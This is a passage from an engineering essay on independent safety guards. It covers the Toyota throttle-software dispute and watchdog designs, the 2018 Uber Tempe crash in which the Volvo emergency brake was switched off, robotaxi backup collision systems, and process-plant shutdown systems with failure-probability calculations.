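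One row helps settle what reset the watchdog, a point on which NASA and Barr disagree. The 15 undetected deaths include that of the "idle task", which has the lowest priority in most operating systems. If that was true here, then under NASA's account, killing it should have restarted the computer. In at least one test the computer did not restart, which favours Barr's account.

Two of the tests deliberately killed Task X in a moving car. In one, the driver was using cruise control to return to a set speed of 68 mph when the task stopped. The car accelerated past 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for about 30 seconds, until the driver braked. In the other, the driver was pressing both pedals when the task stopped. The throttle stayed open for more than 30 seconds at about 45 mph and closed only after the driver fully released the brake.

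These fault-injection experiments show what happens after a task dies, but not how often tasks die. Each of 24 tasks can be alive or dead, so there are 2^24 − 1, or 16,777,215, combinations with at least one dead task to test, and the outcome can also depend on what the car and driver are doing at the time.

### NASA's search for a cause

NASA's software study lasted four months in 2010. Its engineers ran several code-analysis tools, built mathematical models of the throttle functions, and checked the models against real vehicles. They also took six cars whose owners had complained and exposed them to radio interference well above certification levels. Some of the engines slowed or stalled, but none of the cars accelerated.

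NASA reasoned that software could explain the reports only if a fault in the main processor opened the throttle while fuel injection and ignition kept working. The processor would also have to keep resetting the watchdog and communicating normally with the monitor chip. NASA searched the code for a path that would do all this and found none. It also noted that the program refreshed most of its data at least every 16 milliseconds, so a wrong value would have to persist for seconds or minutes despite the refreshes.

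Barr argued that task death was the fault NASA had been looking for. It explains how a wrong value could persist while the fuel and ignition tasks keep running. The death of Task X can hold an open throttle open, or leave in place a wrong value that another error has written, but it does not by itself open a closed throttle.

NASA also worked from some information that the plaintiffs' experts say was wrong. It said the 2005 Camry's main processor had memory that corrects single-bit errors, apparently because Toyota had told it so. Barr and Koopman both say it did not. Barr also calculated that the *stack*, an area of working memory that grows and shrinks as functions call one another, could become 94% full, while Toyota had told NASA 41%. His figure leaves out functions that call themselves, which would use more. The operating system's task data lay just beyond the stack, so an overflow could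 have stopped tasks from running, though nobody showed that an overflow had happened on the road.

NASA did not find the electronics to be a likely cause of large throttle openings, but wrote that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went further than NASA when he announced the results, saying in the U.S. Department of Transportation's release, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas."

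Complaint records show no consistent rise when Toyota introduced electronic throttles. Complaints increased slightly for some models and stayed level or fell slightly for others, but they rose clearly after publicity about the problem. The electronics are therefore unlikely to have caused most of the complaints. The records cannot rule out a rare fault, because a handful of extra cases would be hard to notice among reports of stuck pedals and drivers pressing the wrong pedal.

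Physical evidence of a rare software fault would be hard to find afterwards. NASA says in its software appendix that the car's event recorder did not record processor restarts, and Barr complained that switching the car off and on again removed the signs of a software failure. NASA found no traces of such a failure in six complaint vehicles, but this is weak evidence that none had occurred. For the same reason, Barr could not point to traces of one.

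### A weak design and a particular crash

The Oklahoma trial, *Bookout v. Toyota*, concerned a 2007 crash in which a 2005 Camry left a highway and failed to stop. The driver, Jean Bookout, was injured and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Barr and Koopman testified for the plaintiffs. The jury awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's estate, and Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

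Toyota's lawyer blamed the driver, suggesting that Bookout had pumped the accelerator by mistake and reached the brake too late. According to Koopman, Toyota's software expert told the court that no realistic fault in the throttle system explained the crash, and that the fail-safes would catch any realistic failure. Koopman also reports that Toyota still denied in 2014 that the system was flawed. The company had also denied the claims in a separate lawsuit over lost vehicle value, which it settled for $1.6 billion in 2012. The $1.2 billion penalty it accepted in 2014 concerned only its statements about floor mats and sticking pedals. Neither payment shows that the software was at fault.

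The plaintiffs had some evidence that the throttle was open during the crash. The car left about 150 feet of skid marks, longer than their experts expected with a closed throttle. Inspectors found no mechanical fault, and photographs showed no sign of a trapped pedal. Barr concluded that Task X had more likely than not stopped running without being detected, although he could not identify the software defect with certainty.

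His theory has trouble with the moments before the crash. At trial he accepted that Bookout had braked successfully to leave the highway and that the acceleration began on the exit ramp. Suppose Task X died at about that time. What happened next depends on where her foot was:

- **On the accelerator.** The throttle stays open at first, but pressing the brake triggers the echo check, which closes it about 0.2 seconds later.
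- **On the brake.** She had already lifted her foot from the accelerator, and moving a foot between pedals takes much longer than 8 milliseconds. Task X would have run during the movement and set the throttle to idle. Its death then leaves the throttle at idle.
- **On neither pedal.** Task X would again have set the throttle to idle, unless it died within the few milliseconds after she released the accelerator. In that case the echo check would act when she braked.

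In all three cases the brakes should have stopped the car. For a car to run away, something else must also go wrong. One possibility is that the echo check failed. Barr called it less than fully reliable, but it worked in every test he described. The other possibility is that a second memory error changed the throttle variable to a large value. Barr argued that one corruption often leads to others. Such an error could open the throttle while Bookout was braking, and the echo check would then not act until she released the pedal. This sequence is possible, but Barr identified no bug that would produce it.

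Neither of his two driving tests reproduced the crash. One used cruise control, which he accepted was off during the crash. The other had the driver pressing both pedals, while his account of the crash assumed that Bookout had made no pedal error.

The evidence that the design was weak is much stronger than the evidence that it caused this crash. Evidence of the weakness comes from the code, the placement of the fail-safes and tests that other engineers could repeat. Blaming the design for the crash depends on circumstantial evidence that the throttle was open and on a chain of faults that left no trace. A civil jury had only to decide what was more likely than not, so its verdict does not settle the engineering question of whether the design caused the crash. An engineer designing the next throttle doesn't need the answer, because a fail-safe that stops working when the function it guards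 fails is worth moving whether or not it has caused a death.

### Rare faults in a large fleet

Toyota reported about 11 million hours of testing on individual software modules and 35 million miles of driving tests between 2005 and 2010. Koopman's estimate of hardware faults shows why even that much testing can miss a dangerous failure. Particles of radiation sometimes flip bits in memory or disturb a processor's logic. He starts from published rates of one hardware fault per chip every 10,000 to 100,000 hours, takes the more favourable figure, and assumes that 2% of faults are dangerous:

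- One fault per 100,000 hours × 2% = 0.2 dangerous faults per million hours
- 430,000 Camrys built in a year × 365 hours of driving each = about 157 million hours a year
- 157 × 0.2 = about 31 dangerous faults a year, or one every 11.6 days

The less favourable rate gives a result ten times higher, more than 300 a year. Each year, the cars from a single model year spend about 14 times as many hours on the road as Toyota reported for all its module testing.

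The estimate is useful for its scale, but 31 dangerous faults would not necessarily cause 31 cars to run away. NASA puts reports of unintended acceleration, from every cause, at about one per 100,000 vehicles a year, which would be about four a year for 430,000 cars. Many incidents go unreported, but the gap suggests that most of the faults Koopman counts as dangerous either have some other effect or are caught by a working fail-safe. His calculation also covers only one chip and leaves out software faults. It supports designing for hardware faults that will certainly occur somewhere in the fleet, but it doesn't show how often they will open a throttle.

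### Distance travelled before a restart

A watchdog that eventually acts may still act too late. Barr found that Toyota's allowed the car to misbehave during processor overloads lasting up to 1.5 seconds. At 30 metres per second, or about 67 mph, a car travels 1.5 × 30 = 45 metres in that time. Other delays in the system look like this at the same speed:

| Event | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
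| One cycle of the throttle calculation | 8 milliseconds | 0.24 metres |
| Restart of the main processor | 94 milliseconds | 2.8 metres |
| Brake echo check closes the throttle | About 0.2 seconds | 6 metres |
| Longest overload without a restart | 1.5 seconds | 45 metres |
| Task X dead with no fail-safe acting, as in the tests | 30 seconds | 900 metres |

After a 1.5-second overload, the restart would bring the total delay to about 1.6 seconds, during which the car would travel about 48 metres. Detecting the overload takes up nearly all of that time, so a faster restart would hardly help.

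A shorter watchdog timeout would have caused more spurious trips, but these would have done little harm in this car. NASA and Barr agree that a driver would barely notice a restart at speed, and the motor loses power during a restart, so the springs start to close the throttle. Toyota could therefore have used a much shorter timeout. Designers have less freedom with systems that take minutes to restart or cannot safely pause.

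### Watchdogs from weakest to strongest

The designs below run roughly from weakest to strongest. Each later one can include the checks of those before it.

| Design | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simple timeout | The whole processor freezes | One task dies while other code keeps resetting the timer |
| Time window | Runaway code resets the timer too often | One task dies while the resets stay on schedule |
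| Check-in by every task | Task X dies | Task X runs on time but computes the wrong angle |
| Question and answer with a separate chip | The processor keeps time but makes arithmetic errors | The throttle formula is wrong, but the test questions do not use it |
| E-Gas, with three levels | The engine produces more power than the pedal calls for | Both pedal sensors give matching false readings |

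What a simple timeout can detect depends on which part of the software resets it. Koopman calls resetting it from a timer interrupt "usually a bad sign", because the interrupt can keep running after nearly everything else has stopped. Resetting it from the lowest-priority task is better, since that task runs only when more urgent work leaves time for it. Even then, the watchdog checks only whether the processor has time to spare, so it doesn't detect the death of another task, which leaves the processor with plenty of spare time.

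A watchdog with a time window rejects resets that come too early as well as too late. For example, the software might have to reset the timer between 8 and 12 milliseconds after the previous reset. This catches a program stuck in a small loop that contains the reset instruction, which would satisfy a simple timeout indefinitely. The watchdog needs its own clock, because if it shares the processor's clock and that clock slows down, the window stretches by the same amount and the watchdog accepts late resets.

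To catch a dead task, the watchdog has to depend on all of them. One way is to have each task count its completed runs, and to let a supervisor reset the timer only when every count is right:

```
each task, when it finishes a run:
    count[task] = count[task] + 1

supervisor, every 40 milliseconds:
    if every count is within its expected range:
        reset the watchdog timer
    set all counts to zero
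```

Task X should finish five runs in 40 milliseconds, so the supervisor might accept four to six. In the worst case, Task X dies just after its fourth run, and the supervisor accepts the count and resets the hardware timer once more. If the timer expires 50 milliseconds after its last reset, it will expire within about 70 milliseconds of the task's death. The restart takes another 94 milliseconds, so the driver regains control after roughly 0.16 seconds, during which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels about 5 metres. If the supervisor itself dies, nothing resets the timer and the processor also restarts.

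Several of the Camry's tasks seem from their names to run at fixed angles of engine rotation, so the supervisor would have to adjust their expected ranges to the engine's speed. A task that runs every 30 degrees would run about every 8 milliseconds at 600 revolutions per minute, but every 0.8 milliseconds at 6,000. A fixed range wide enough for both speeds would hardly test anything. Adjusting the range takes extra work, but Barr told the jury that suitable designs were well known and that Toyota's own 2005 Prius had a better watchdog.

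Check-ins prove only that tasks have run. In a question-and-answer watchdog, a separate chip sends the main processor a changing question, often just a number, and the processor must return the correct answer within a time window. Designers can build the answer from several pieces, each produced by a different part of the program or by a test of the processor's arithmetic, so that the answer is wrong if the program skips a part or the processor calculates incorrectly. After a set number of errors, the chip cuts off the output. The throttle calculation itself can still contain a mistake even if every answer is correct.

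Many engine controllers use the E-Gas monitoring concept, which a group of German carmakers developed for this problem. It has three levels. The first is the ordinary engine control software. The second runs on the same processor but separately calculates how much torque the driver's pedal position permits. It compares that limit with an estimate of the engine's actual torque and cuts the power if the estimate is higher. Because the first two levels share a processor, the third includes a separate chip that tests that processor and can switch off the throttle's power stage through its own circuit.

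In the Camry, the second level's comparison could have detected a throttle that stayed open after the driver released the pedal, provided the comparison ran outside Task X. But the comparison would still have depended on the pedal sensors. In one failed pedal, NASA found that a *tin whisker*, a hair-thin crystal of metal, had partly connected the two sensor signals. Combined with a specific second fault, this could in theory have imitated a pressed pedal. NASA found no evidence that this combination had occurred on the road, but if it had, every level of E-Gas would have received the same false request for power.

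Barr proposed a smaller change, which he said was in line with the third level of E-Gas. If the driver is braking and the throttle is not closing, the monitor chip should restart the main computer. The chip already had the necessary signals and enough spare capacity, so he put the cost per car at zero. Like the Therac-25's single-pulse circuit, this rule responds to a dangerous condition whatever caused it. But it does nothing until the driver brakes, and restarting the computer will not free a jammed throttle valve.

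NASA also saw value in letting the brake override the throttle, which it called a broad defence against electronic, software and mechanical failures. Toyota added a brake override to the 2010 Camry and, according to Koopman, put it in Task X.

Stronger designs are now easier to adopt. AUTOSAR, a software standard Toyota helped develop, includes a watchdog manager that checks whether a task runs often enough, takes the right amount of time between two checkpoints, and passes its checkpoints in the right order. Manufacturers also sell power-supply chips with a question-and-answer watchdog and a separate output for switching off motors and valves. A developer still has to decide where the checkpoints go and what the output disconnects. Without a checkpoint in Task X, an AUTOSAR watchdog manager would not detect that the task had stopped, just as Toyota's watchdog did not.

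## Uber's test car in Tempe: an emergency brake switched off whenever the automated driver was on

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. Volvo had built it with an automatic emergency brake that could detect pedestrians using separate sensors and software. The brake was therefore far more independent of Uber's system than Toyota's fail-safes were of Task X, but it turned off whenever someone engaged Uber's system.

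The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was the Uber operator's failure to watch the road. She sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB also attributed the crash to Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

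### Two reasons for turning the brake off

Volvo's system, City Safety, warned the driver of a likely collision and braked if the driver did not respond. For pedestrians and cyclists, it worked at speeds up to 43 mph. It was on when a person drove the car and off when Uber's system did. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Volvo gave Uber the access needed to turn City Safety off automatically.

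Volvo and Uber gave the same two reasons for this arrangement. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The brake module, which carries out braking commands, also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one.

Both problems came from the kind of shared resource Kopetz tells designers to look for, a radio band in one case and a brake module in the other. Uber could have changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on a priority rule, as it did after the crash. Instead, it switched off the emergency brake whenever the automated driver was on, which left the car with less protection under experimental software than under a human driver.

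Uber relied on the operator to intervene in an emergency, but it had weakened that protection too. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, who did both jobs. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. On the night of the crash, the operator was looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB notes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, especially when it seldom fails.

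### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software then changed its classification of her several times:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
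| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the program kept treating her as a new object with no past movement. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

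At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the object. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency.

It then began what Uber called *action suppression*, a one-second period in which it withheld braking. Uber had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over, but the software did not alert her when the period began.

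When suppression ended 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had looked up about one second before impact, and she took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. A watchdog would probably have found nothing wrong either, because the software was still running and producing predictions. A guard that independently measured the danger ahead of the car could have helped.

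### Why Uber's system did not brake hard

Uber limited the car's automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or 0.71 g. It also limited *jerk*, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). If braking within these limits would prevent a collision, the system braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it sounded the alert and slowed the car only gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe.

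The jerk limit was especially restrictive because under it the car needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to its maximum permitted deceleration, and the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, which left almost no time to brake.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what other responses would have achieved. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact, travelling at 43 mph and already slowing gently for a turn.

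| Response from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| Gentle slowing, as happened | 39 mph |
| Immediate braking within Uber's limits | About 30 mph |
| Immediate braking with the jerk limit raised to 20 m/s³ | About 22 mph |
| Immediate braking at 0.92 g | Car stops just short |

The last row uses the average deceleration that police found the car could achieve at the site, and it is slightly optimistic because real brakes take a moment to build up force. The other rows show how much speed the car could have lost before impact if Uber's rule had allowed hard braking when it could only soften a collision. At 22 mph, a car has about a third of the kinetic energy it has at 39 mph. The rule also produced the weakest braking in the most serious emergencies, because the permitted braking could not prevent those collisions.

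### Volvo's simulation of its own brake

After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded if it had been on. The company modelled 20 variations of the woman's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. It assumed that the sensors worked ideally, that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, and that the driver did nothing.

In the simulation, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and braking began 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of the 20 variations. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

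Volvo's simulated brake acted only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Most of the difference in outcome came from what each system did next. The two systems' warnings were much further apart in time, because Uber's alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. Volvo's warning might have made the operator look up in time to brake, but the simulation did not account for this.

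A simulation by the brake's maker can show how the system's logic would respond to good information, but not whether the sensors would have provided that information for a woman in dark clothes at night. If detection came a quarter of a second late, a car at 43 mph would travel nearly 5 metres further before braking. A car that still needs 5 metres to stop under full braking is moving at about 21 mph.

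The simulations also assumed that she would keep walking. The simulated car avoided her by slowing enough for her to walk out of its path, so more of the variations might have ended in a collision if she had hesitated. Volvo chose the 20 variations to cover a range of movements, so 17 out of 20 does not mean she had an 85% chance of escaping.

The results also don't fit easily with City Safety's stated limits. The system could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. From 43 mph, those reductions would leave the car going 13 to 15 mph, faster than in any of the simulated impacts. The NTSB does not explain the difference. The car was also at the top of the speed range in which the system worked.

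Tests by other organisations support Volvo's general conclusion. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, drove a standard XC90 of the same model year at the correct speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In tests by Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, another Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph. The NTSB concludes that a standard XC90 "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

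But Uber had added radars to the standard car that used the same frequencies as Volvo's own. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it left out the interference that the companies had feared. It is therefore good evidence that Uber gave up valuable protection, but weaker evidence that leaving the brake on without changing the radars would have saved the woman.

### Two commands for one brake

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, nine months after the crash. It had moved its radars to a frequency that did not interfere with Volvo's, and the two companies had agreed on priorities for conflicting braking commands. Volvo's warning and brake now stayed on while Uber's system drove. Uber also removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. At that limit, the car can brake at 7 m/s² after 0.35 seconds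 instead of 1.4.

Uber also changed the driving software so that it kept an object's past positions when the classification changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Like AECL's patches to the Therac-25, these changes correct known errors, while leaving Volvo's brake on also offers some protection against errors nobody has found.

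The rule that decides which command wins when the strategy loop and the safety function disagree is called *arbitration*. According to the NTSB, the priority between Uber's system and Volvo's depended on the circumstances, but it does not give the rule itself. The simplest possibilities each have a drawback:

| Rule | Drawback |
|---|---|
| The driving system wins | The guard cannot correct a wrong decision |
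| The guard wins | A gentle command from the guard can replace harder braking by the driving system |
| The harder braking wins | A false alarm in either system brakes the car |
| Both must agree | Either system can prevent a necessary stop |

The third rule would have let Volvo's brake act at Tempe. The fourth would not, because Uber's system never asked for hard braking.

Suppose, for illustration, that each system misses one hazard in 100 and brakes falsely once every 10,000 miles. If their errors are independent and the car follows whichever system brakes harder, it misses one hazard in 10,000 but brakes falsely about once every 5,000 miles. If the car brakes only when both systems agree, false braking almost disappears, but it misses about two hazards in 100. In practice, the benefit of following the harder braking is smaller because darkness or heavy rain can affect both systems at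 once.

Deciding which system should have priority is harder when one of them plans to steer. When Uber's software planned to steer around the woman, hard braking by Volvo's system would have used some of the tyres' grip, leaving less for the turn. The better response depends on whether the path to the side is clear, and if the driving system has misjudged the object, it may have misjudged the path too. That may be why the two companies did not give one system priority in every case.

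Where the arbitration rule runs matters as much as the rule itself. If it runs in the main driving computer, a fault there can block the guard's command. The brake module is a better place because it is outside the driving system, although both systems still depend on it. The location of the guard's off switch matters for the same reason. Engaging Uber's automated driver automatically disabled the emergency brake, which in effect gave the driving system permission to turn off its own guard, a permission the trading agent did not have.

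### Braking for nothing

Uber had reason to worry about false alarms. In April 2024, two motorcyclists ran into the back of test cars operated by Zoox, a robotaxi company, after the cars braked unnecessarily hard. According to the chronology Zoox gave NHTSA, one car had braked for a cyclist beside it, and the other had wrongly predicted a collision as a motorcycle came up quickly from behind. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that Zoox's driving system had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries.

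Zoox told the regulator that it did not consider either braking problem a defect, but in March 2025 it recalled the software in 258 vehicles, which it had already updated. The following month, one of its empty robotaxis hit a car in Las Vegas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) describes the opposite problem, in which the software, at speeds above 40 mph, could assign high confidence to an incorrect prediction of another vehicle's movement and then be unable to avoid a collision. A developer has to control both kinds of error, though the two recalls do not prove that fixing one caused the other.

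A simple calculation shows where to set the threshold for braking. Let *p* be the probability that a hazard is real, *H* the harm that braking would prevent if it is, and *F* the harm that braking would cause if it is not. Braking is the better choice when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*)

If braking for a real hazard prevents 100 times as much harm as a false stop causes, the car should brake whenever the probability that the hazard is real is above 1/101, or about 1%. That threshold can produce many false stops for each real hazard, as sensitive trips do in process plants. The threshold rises when a motorcycle is close behind, because a false stop would do more harm, and falls almost to zero on an empty road.

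Waiting for more evidence improves the estimate of *p*, but it also reduces *H*, because late braking prevents less harm. At 43 mph, a car travels about 19 metres during one second of suppression. The Therac-25's wait for three high readings similarly reduced the harm a shutdown could prevent. A car can brake moderately while it checks the hazard and release the brakes if the alarm proves false, but Uber's system withheld emergency braking for the full second.

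Uber said it saw no increase in false alarms after it removed suppression. But at the time it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe. A car has more time to collect evidence before it must brake at lower speeds, so we can't infer much from the result about how the change would have worked on the road where the woman died.

### Backup collision avoidance in robotaxis

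Robotaxis have no one in the driver's seat, so they need something else to catch a bad decision. *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), republished by CleanTechnica, describes an extra layer of collision checking in Zoox's vehicles. This layer uses its own perception and algorithms to examine the path planned by the main system, and can intervene if the path is unsafe. According to a Zoox job notice, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, it processes raw sensor data in parallel with the main software, so it does not have to rely on the main software's classifications, which is where Uber's car failed at Tempe.

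The separation is incomplete. A second notice, *director collision avoidance system*, posted on Climatebase, lists lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar, cameras and infrared as inputs to the backup. Both notices suggest that the backup uses the same sensors as the main software. If so, a dirty lens could affect both systems. Zoox's framework describes separate perception and algorithms but doesn't specify a separate computer.

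Zoox's patent applications describe one way to handle arbitration, though they do not show what the company's cars run. In *Collision Avoidance System With Trajectory Validation* (2022), King, Packer and colleagues describe a secondary system that checks the primary system's work. The primary system supplies one path for normal driving and another for a contingency such as slowing down. According to the abstract, the car follows the normal path if it passes the checks and otherwise turns to the contingency path. In a related application, King, Smeds and colleagues also let the secondary system slow the car, change lanes or swerve when it detects an error.

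This arrangement resolves many conflicts before any command reaches the brakes. Aircraft designers use a related idea when they have a simpler controller take over from a complex one. But the primary system produces both the contingency path and the rejected path, so both may contain the same mistake. The secondary system therefore has to check the contingency path too and be able to brake without it.

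Waymo, another robotaxi company, says its cars have a second computer that runs constantly in the background and can stop the car safely if the main one fails. The cars also have a second braking system, separate power supplies, and independent collision avoidance systems that can slow or stop the car when the primary system does not respond. In *A look under our trunk* (2026), Waymo compares its computing hardware to "two independent engines" that normally work as one unit, but either can take over from the other.

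These backups protect against different faults:

| Fault | Backup that could respond |
|---|---|
| The main computer stops working | Waymo's second computer |
| The main software runs normally but plans a collision | Zoox's collision checker; Waymo's backup collision avoidance |
| The main braking system fails | Waymo's second braking system |
| The main and backup software both miss the same hazard | None of these |

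The Tempe crash belongs in the second row. A spare computer that waits for the main one to fail would not have helped, because Uber's main computer was still working. A spare running the same software on the same data would also be likely to make the same mistake after taking over.

Collision avoidance may not cover a hazard of the kind in the last row at all. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 robotaxis because one of them had failed to detect thick smoke in Las Vegas and driven up to an active fire. A car can drive through smoke without hitting anything, so a checker that looks only for collisions could approve the path.

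The descriptions of these backups come from the companies that build them. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) points out that Zoox's safety case rests on the company's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification. An outside tester could learn more by making the main software misclassify a pedestrian, as Uber's did, and measuring how soon the backup applies the brakes.

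## Process plants: a separate safety controller, and what two systems can still share

Oil refineries and chemical plants usually keep their emergency shutdown more separate from the controller than robotaxis do. A *basic process control system* runs the process from hour to hour. A separate *safety instrumented system*, with its own sensors, computer and valves, shuts the process down when a reading passes a limit. Engineers call this shutdown a *trip* and have to calculate how often it will fail. Those calculations show how much protection a plant loses when the two systems, or two parts of the safety system, have something in common.

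### A heater with two controllers

Ed Marszal, who helps write the industry's safety standards, uses a fired heater as his example in a 2025 podcast from his company, Kenexis. In a fired heater, liquid flows through tubes inside a furnace. If the flow stops while the burners stay lit, the tubes overheat and can burst. In some refinery units, the tubes hold hydrogen sulphide and hydrocarbons at more than 1,000 pounds per square inch, so a burst could kill people.

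When the flow drops, the control system can turn the burners down to "minimum fire", a flame too low to damage the tubes. The safety system cuts off the fuel. Cutting the fuel protects the tubes more reliably, but the operators then have to purge the firebox and relight the burners in sequence, and equipment downstream may also need a restart. Tubes can often survive for many minutes without flow, so some companies delay the fuel cutoff to give minimum fire time to work.

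Minimum fire makes the heater safer, but an engineer can't give it much credit. Under IEC 61511, the main international standard for these systems, a company may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from protection in the control system. Marszal says minimum fire probably deserves no credit if a failure of the control loop caused the low flow. He also says a "hot standby", a spare control computer that takes over when the main one stops, doesn't count as redundancy. Such a spare would probably repeat the main computer's mistake, as at Tempe.

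### What the standards allow the two systems to share

IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the current first part of IEC 61511, does not require the safety system (SIS) to be completely separate from the control system. Unless the company builds its control system to the same safety standard, the SIS must be separate "to the extent that the safety integrity of the SIS is not compromised". The two systems may exchange data. They may even use the same sensor or valve if the designer can show that a failure of the control system won't disable the trip.

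The standard is much stricter about a shared device that can both cause an emergency and disable the response to it. Suppose the heater's control loop and its trip use the same flow meter, and the meter sticks at a high reading. The control system closes the valve that feeds the tubes. The safety system receives the same high reading, so it leaves the burners on. IEC 61511 forbids this kind of sharing unless an analysis has confirmed that the overall risk is acceptable.

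Some of the standard's other rules address the same weaknesses seen in the trading agent's bugs. After a trip, the process must normally stay in its safe state until someone resets it, so a restart must not clear the stop. The plant must normally also have a manual stop, such as a push button, that operates the valves without going through the safety computer. If a device doesn't move to its safe position when it loses power or air pressure, the system must detect the loss and raise an alarm.

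US nuclear regulations address separation by specifying what must remain after a shared part fails. The NRC's *Acceptance Criteria and Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control Systems Important to Safety*, a guide for the US regulator's reviewers, includes the General Design Criteria among its tests. Criterion 24 allows the control and protection systems to share a component only if the protection system would still meet all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence without it.

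For example, suppose a reactor trips when any two of four pressure sensors read too high, and the control system also uses one of the four. If the shared sensor fails and upsets the reactor, the other three can still trip it, even if one of them fails too. Sharing this way requires an extra sensor, but that seems better than relying on an argument that the shared one is unlikely to fail.

### From an air gap to a shared computer

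The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry group, describes four ways to arrange the two systems:

| Arrangement | What control and safety share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | No computers, networks or engineering tools; the suppliers often differ too |
| Interfaced | A simple data link |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the workstation that engineers use to program both |
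| Common | The computer itself, though sensors and valves may connect through separate modules |

In 2017 integrated systems were becoming more common, while few plants ran both functions on one computer.

Integrating the safety and control systems can save money, because a plant with one product family needs one set of tools, one stock of spares and one kind of training. It can also improve diagnostics, because a system that can compare more signals can find more faults before anyone needs the trip. The equipment maker ABB argued for full integration in ABB Review's *Integrated but separate*, which describes a safety system that shares its processing unit with the control system.

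The 61508 Association argues that when two suppliers build the two systems, the buyer tends to assume the systems won't fail together, and often nobody checks. A single supplier, it says, has to address the problem openly, usually by designing differences into the hardware and software and having an outside body certify them.

However, the same team may program and maintain both systems, and can make the same mistake in each. Engineers also change control programs far more often than safety programs, and every change to a shared computer could disturb the trip. The trade magazine Control Global argued in 2007 that control systems had become much more robust, but that this did not make them fit to do both jobs. The association thinks a shared computer may have advantages in some circumstances, but warns that it can require significant extra technical and organisational measures. Some of the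 money saved on equipment therefore goes into showing that the design is still safe.

### The odds that a trip fails

A safety valve that has seized open looks like a working one, so operators find the fault only when they test the valve or when it fails to close in an emergency. Engineers call this a *dangerous undetected failure*. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the trip doesn't work when needed.

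Call one complete set of sensor, computer and valve a *channel*. Let *λ* be its rate of dangerous undetected failures and *T* the time between tests. At a time *t* after a test, the chance that the channel has already failed is about *λt*. It rises from zero just after one test to *λT* just before the next, so the average is half of that. With 2 failures per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours):

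- *λT* = 0.000002 × 8,760 = 0.0175
- One channel: *λT* / 2 = 0.0088, or about 0.9%

Now add a second channel, and let either one trip the plant. If they fail independently, the chance that both have failed at time *t* is (*λt*)², and the average over the year is:

- Two independent channels: (*λT*)² / 3 = 0.0001, or about 0.01%

Squaring the figure for one channel would give (*λT*)² / 4, which is too low. Both channels are most likely to be in a failed state late in the year, so their periods of highest risk coincide.

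The second channel appears to make the trip 86 times more reliable. But a common-cause failure can disable both. A technician may calibrate both sensors wrongly on the same afternoon, or the same dirt may clog both. Engineers often represent this with a fraction *β* of failures that hit every channel together. With *β* = 5%:

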